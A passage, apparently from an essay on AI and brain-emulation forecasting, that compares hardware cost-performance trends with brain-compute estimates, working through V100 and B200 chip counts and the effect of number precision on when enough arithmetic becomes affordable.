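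The first three rates are from Shiller's paper and the last is from Sharma's. Performance per dollar determines when a buyer with a fixed budget could afford a brain-sized computer, while the growth of training runs shows how quickly the largest projects expand, mostly by spending more. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a tenfold improvement per dollar every 3.7 to 6.4 years, and wrote that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold error adds only about five years. At 30% a year, the same error adds nearly nine years.

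Bit width affects these dates too. Sandberg and Bostrom predicted that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 if prices followed the supercomputer trend, or in 2023 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. In 2020, $1 million would have bought about 100 V100 chips, ignoring the cost of the rest of the machine. Together, those chips reach 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, just over the target, and about 10¹⁶ with 16-bit numbers. An increase of that size would take about five years on the ordinary-computer trend.

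A large company can already buy enough arithmetic for any estimate in Carlsmith's range. At Shiller's listed 8-bit peak rate for a B200, about 11 chips reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 22 if they can't skip weights of zero, so a tenfold change at this scale affects the price more than the date when a company could buy enough. The roadmap's 10²² FLOP/s for electrical activity within neurons would take 1.1 million B200s at the same listed rate, more than a fifth of the yearly chip production that Shiller estimates. Ten times more would take over two years of production.
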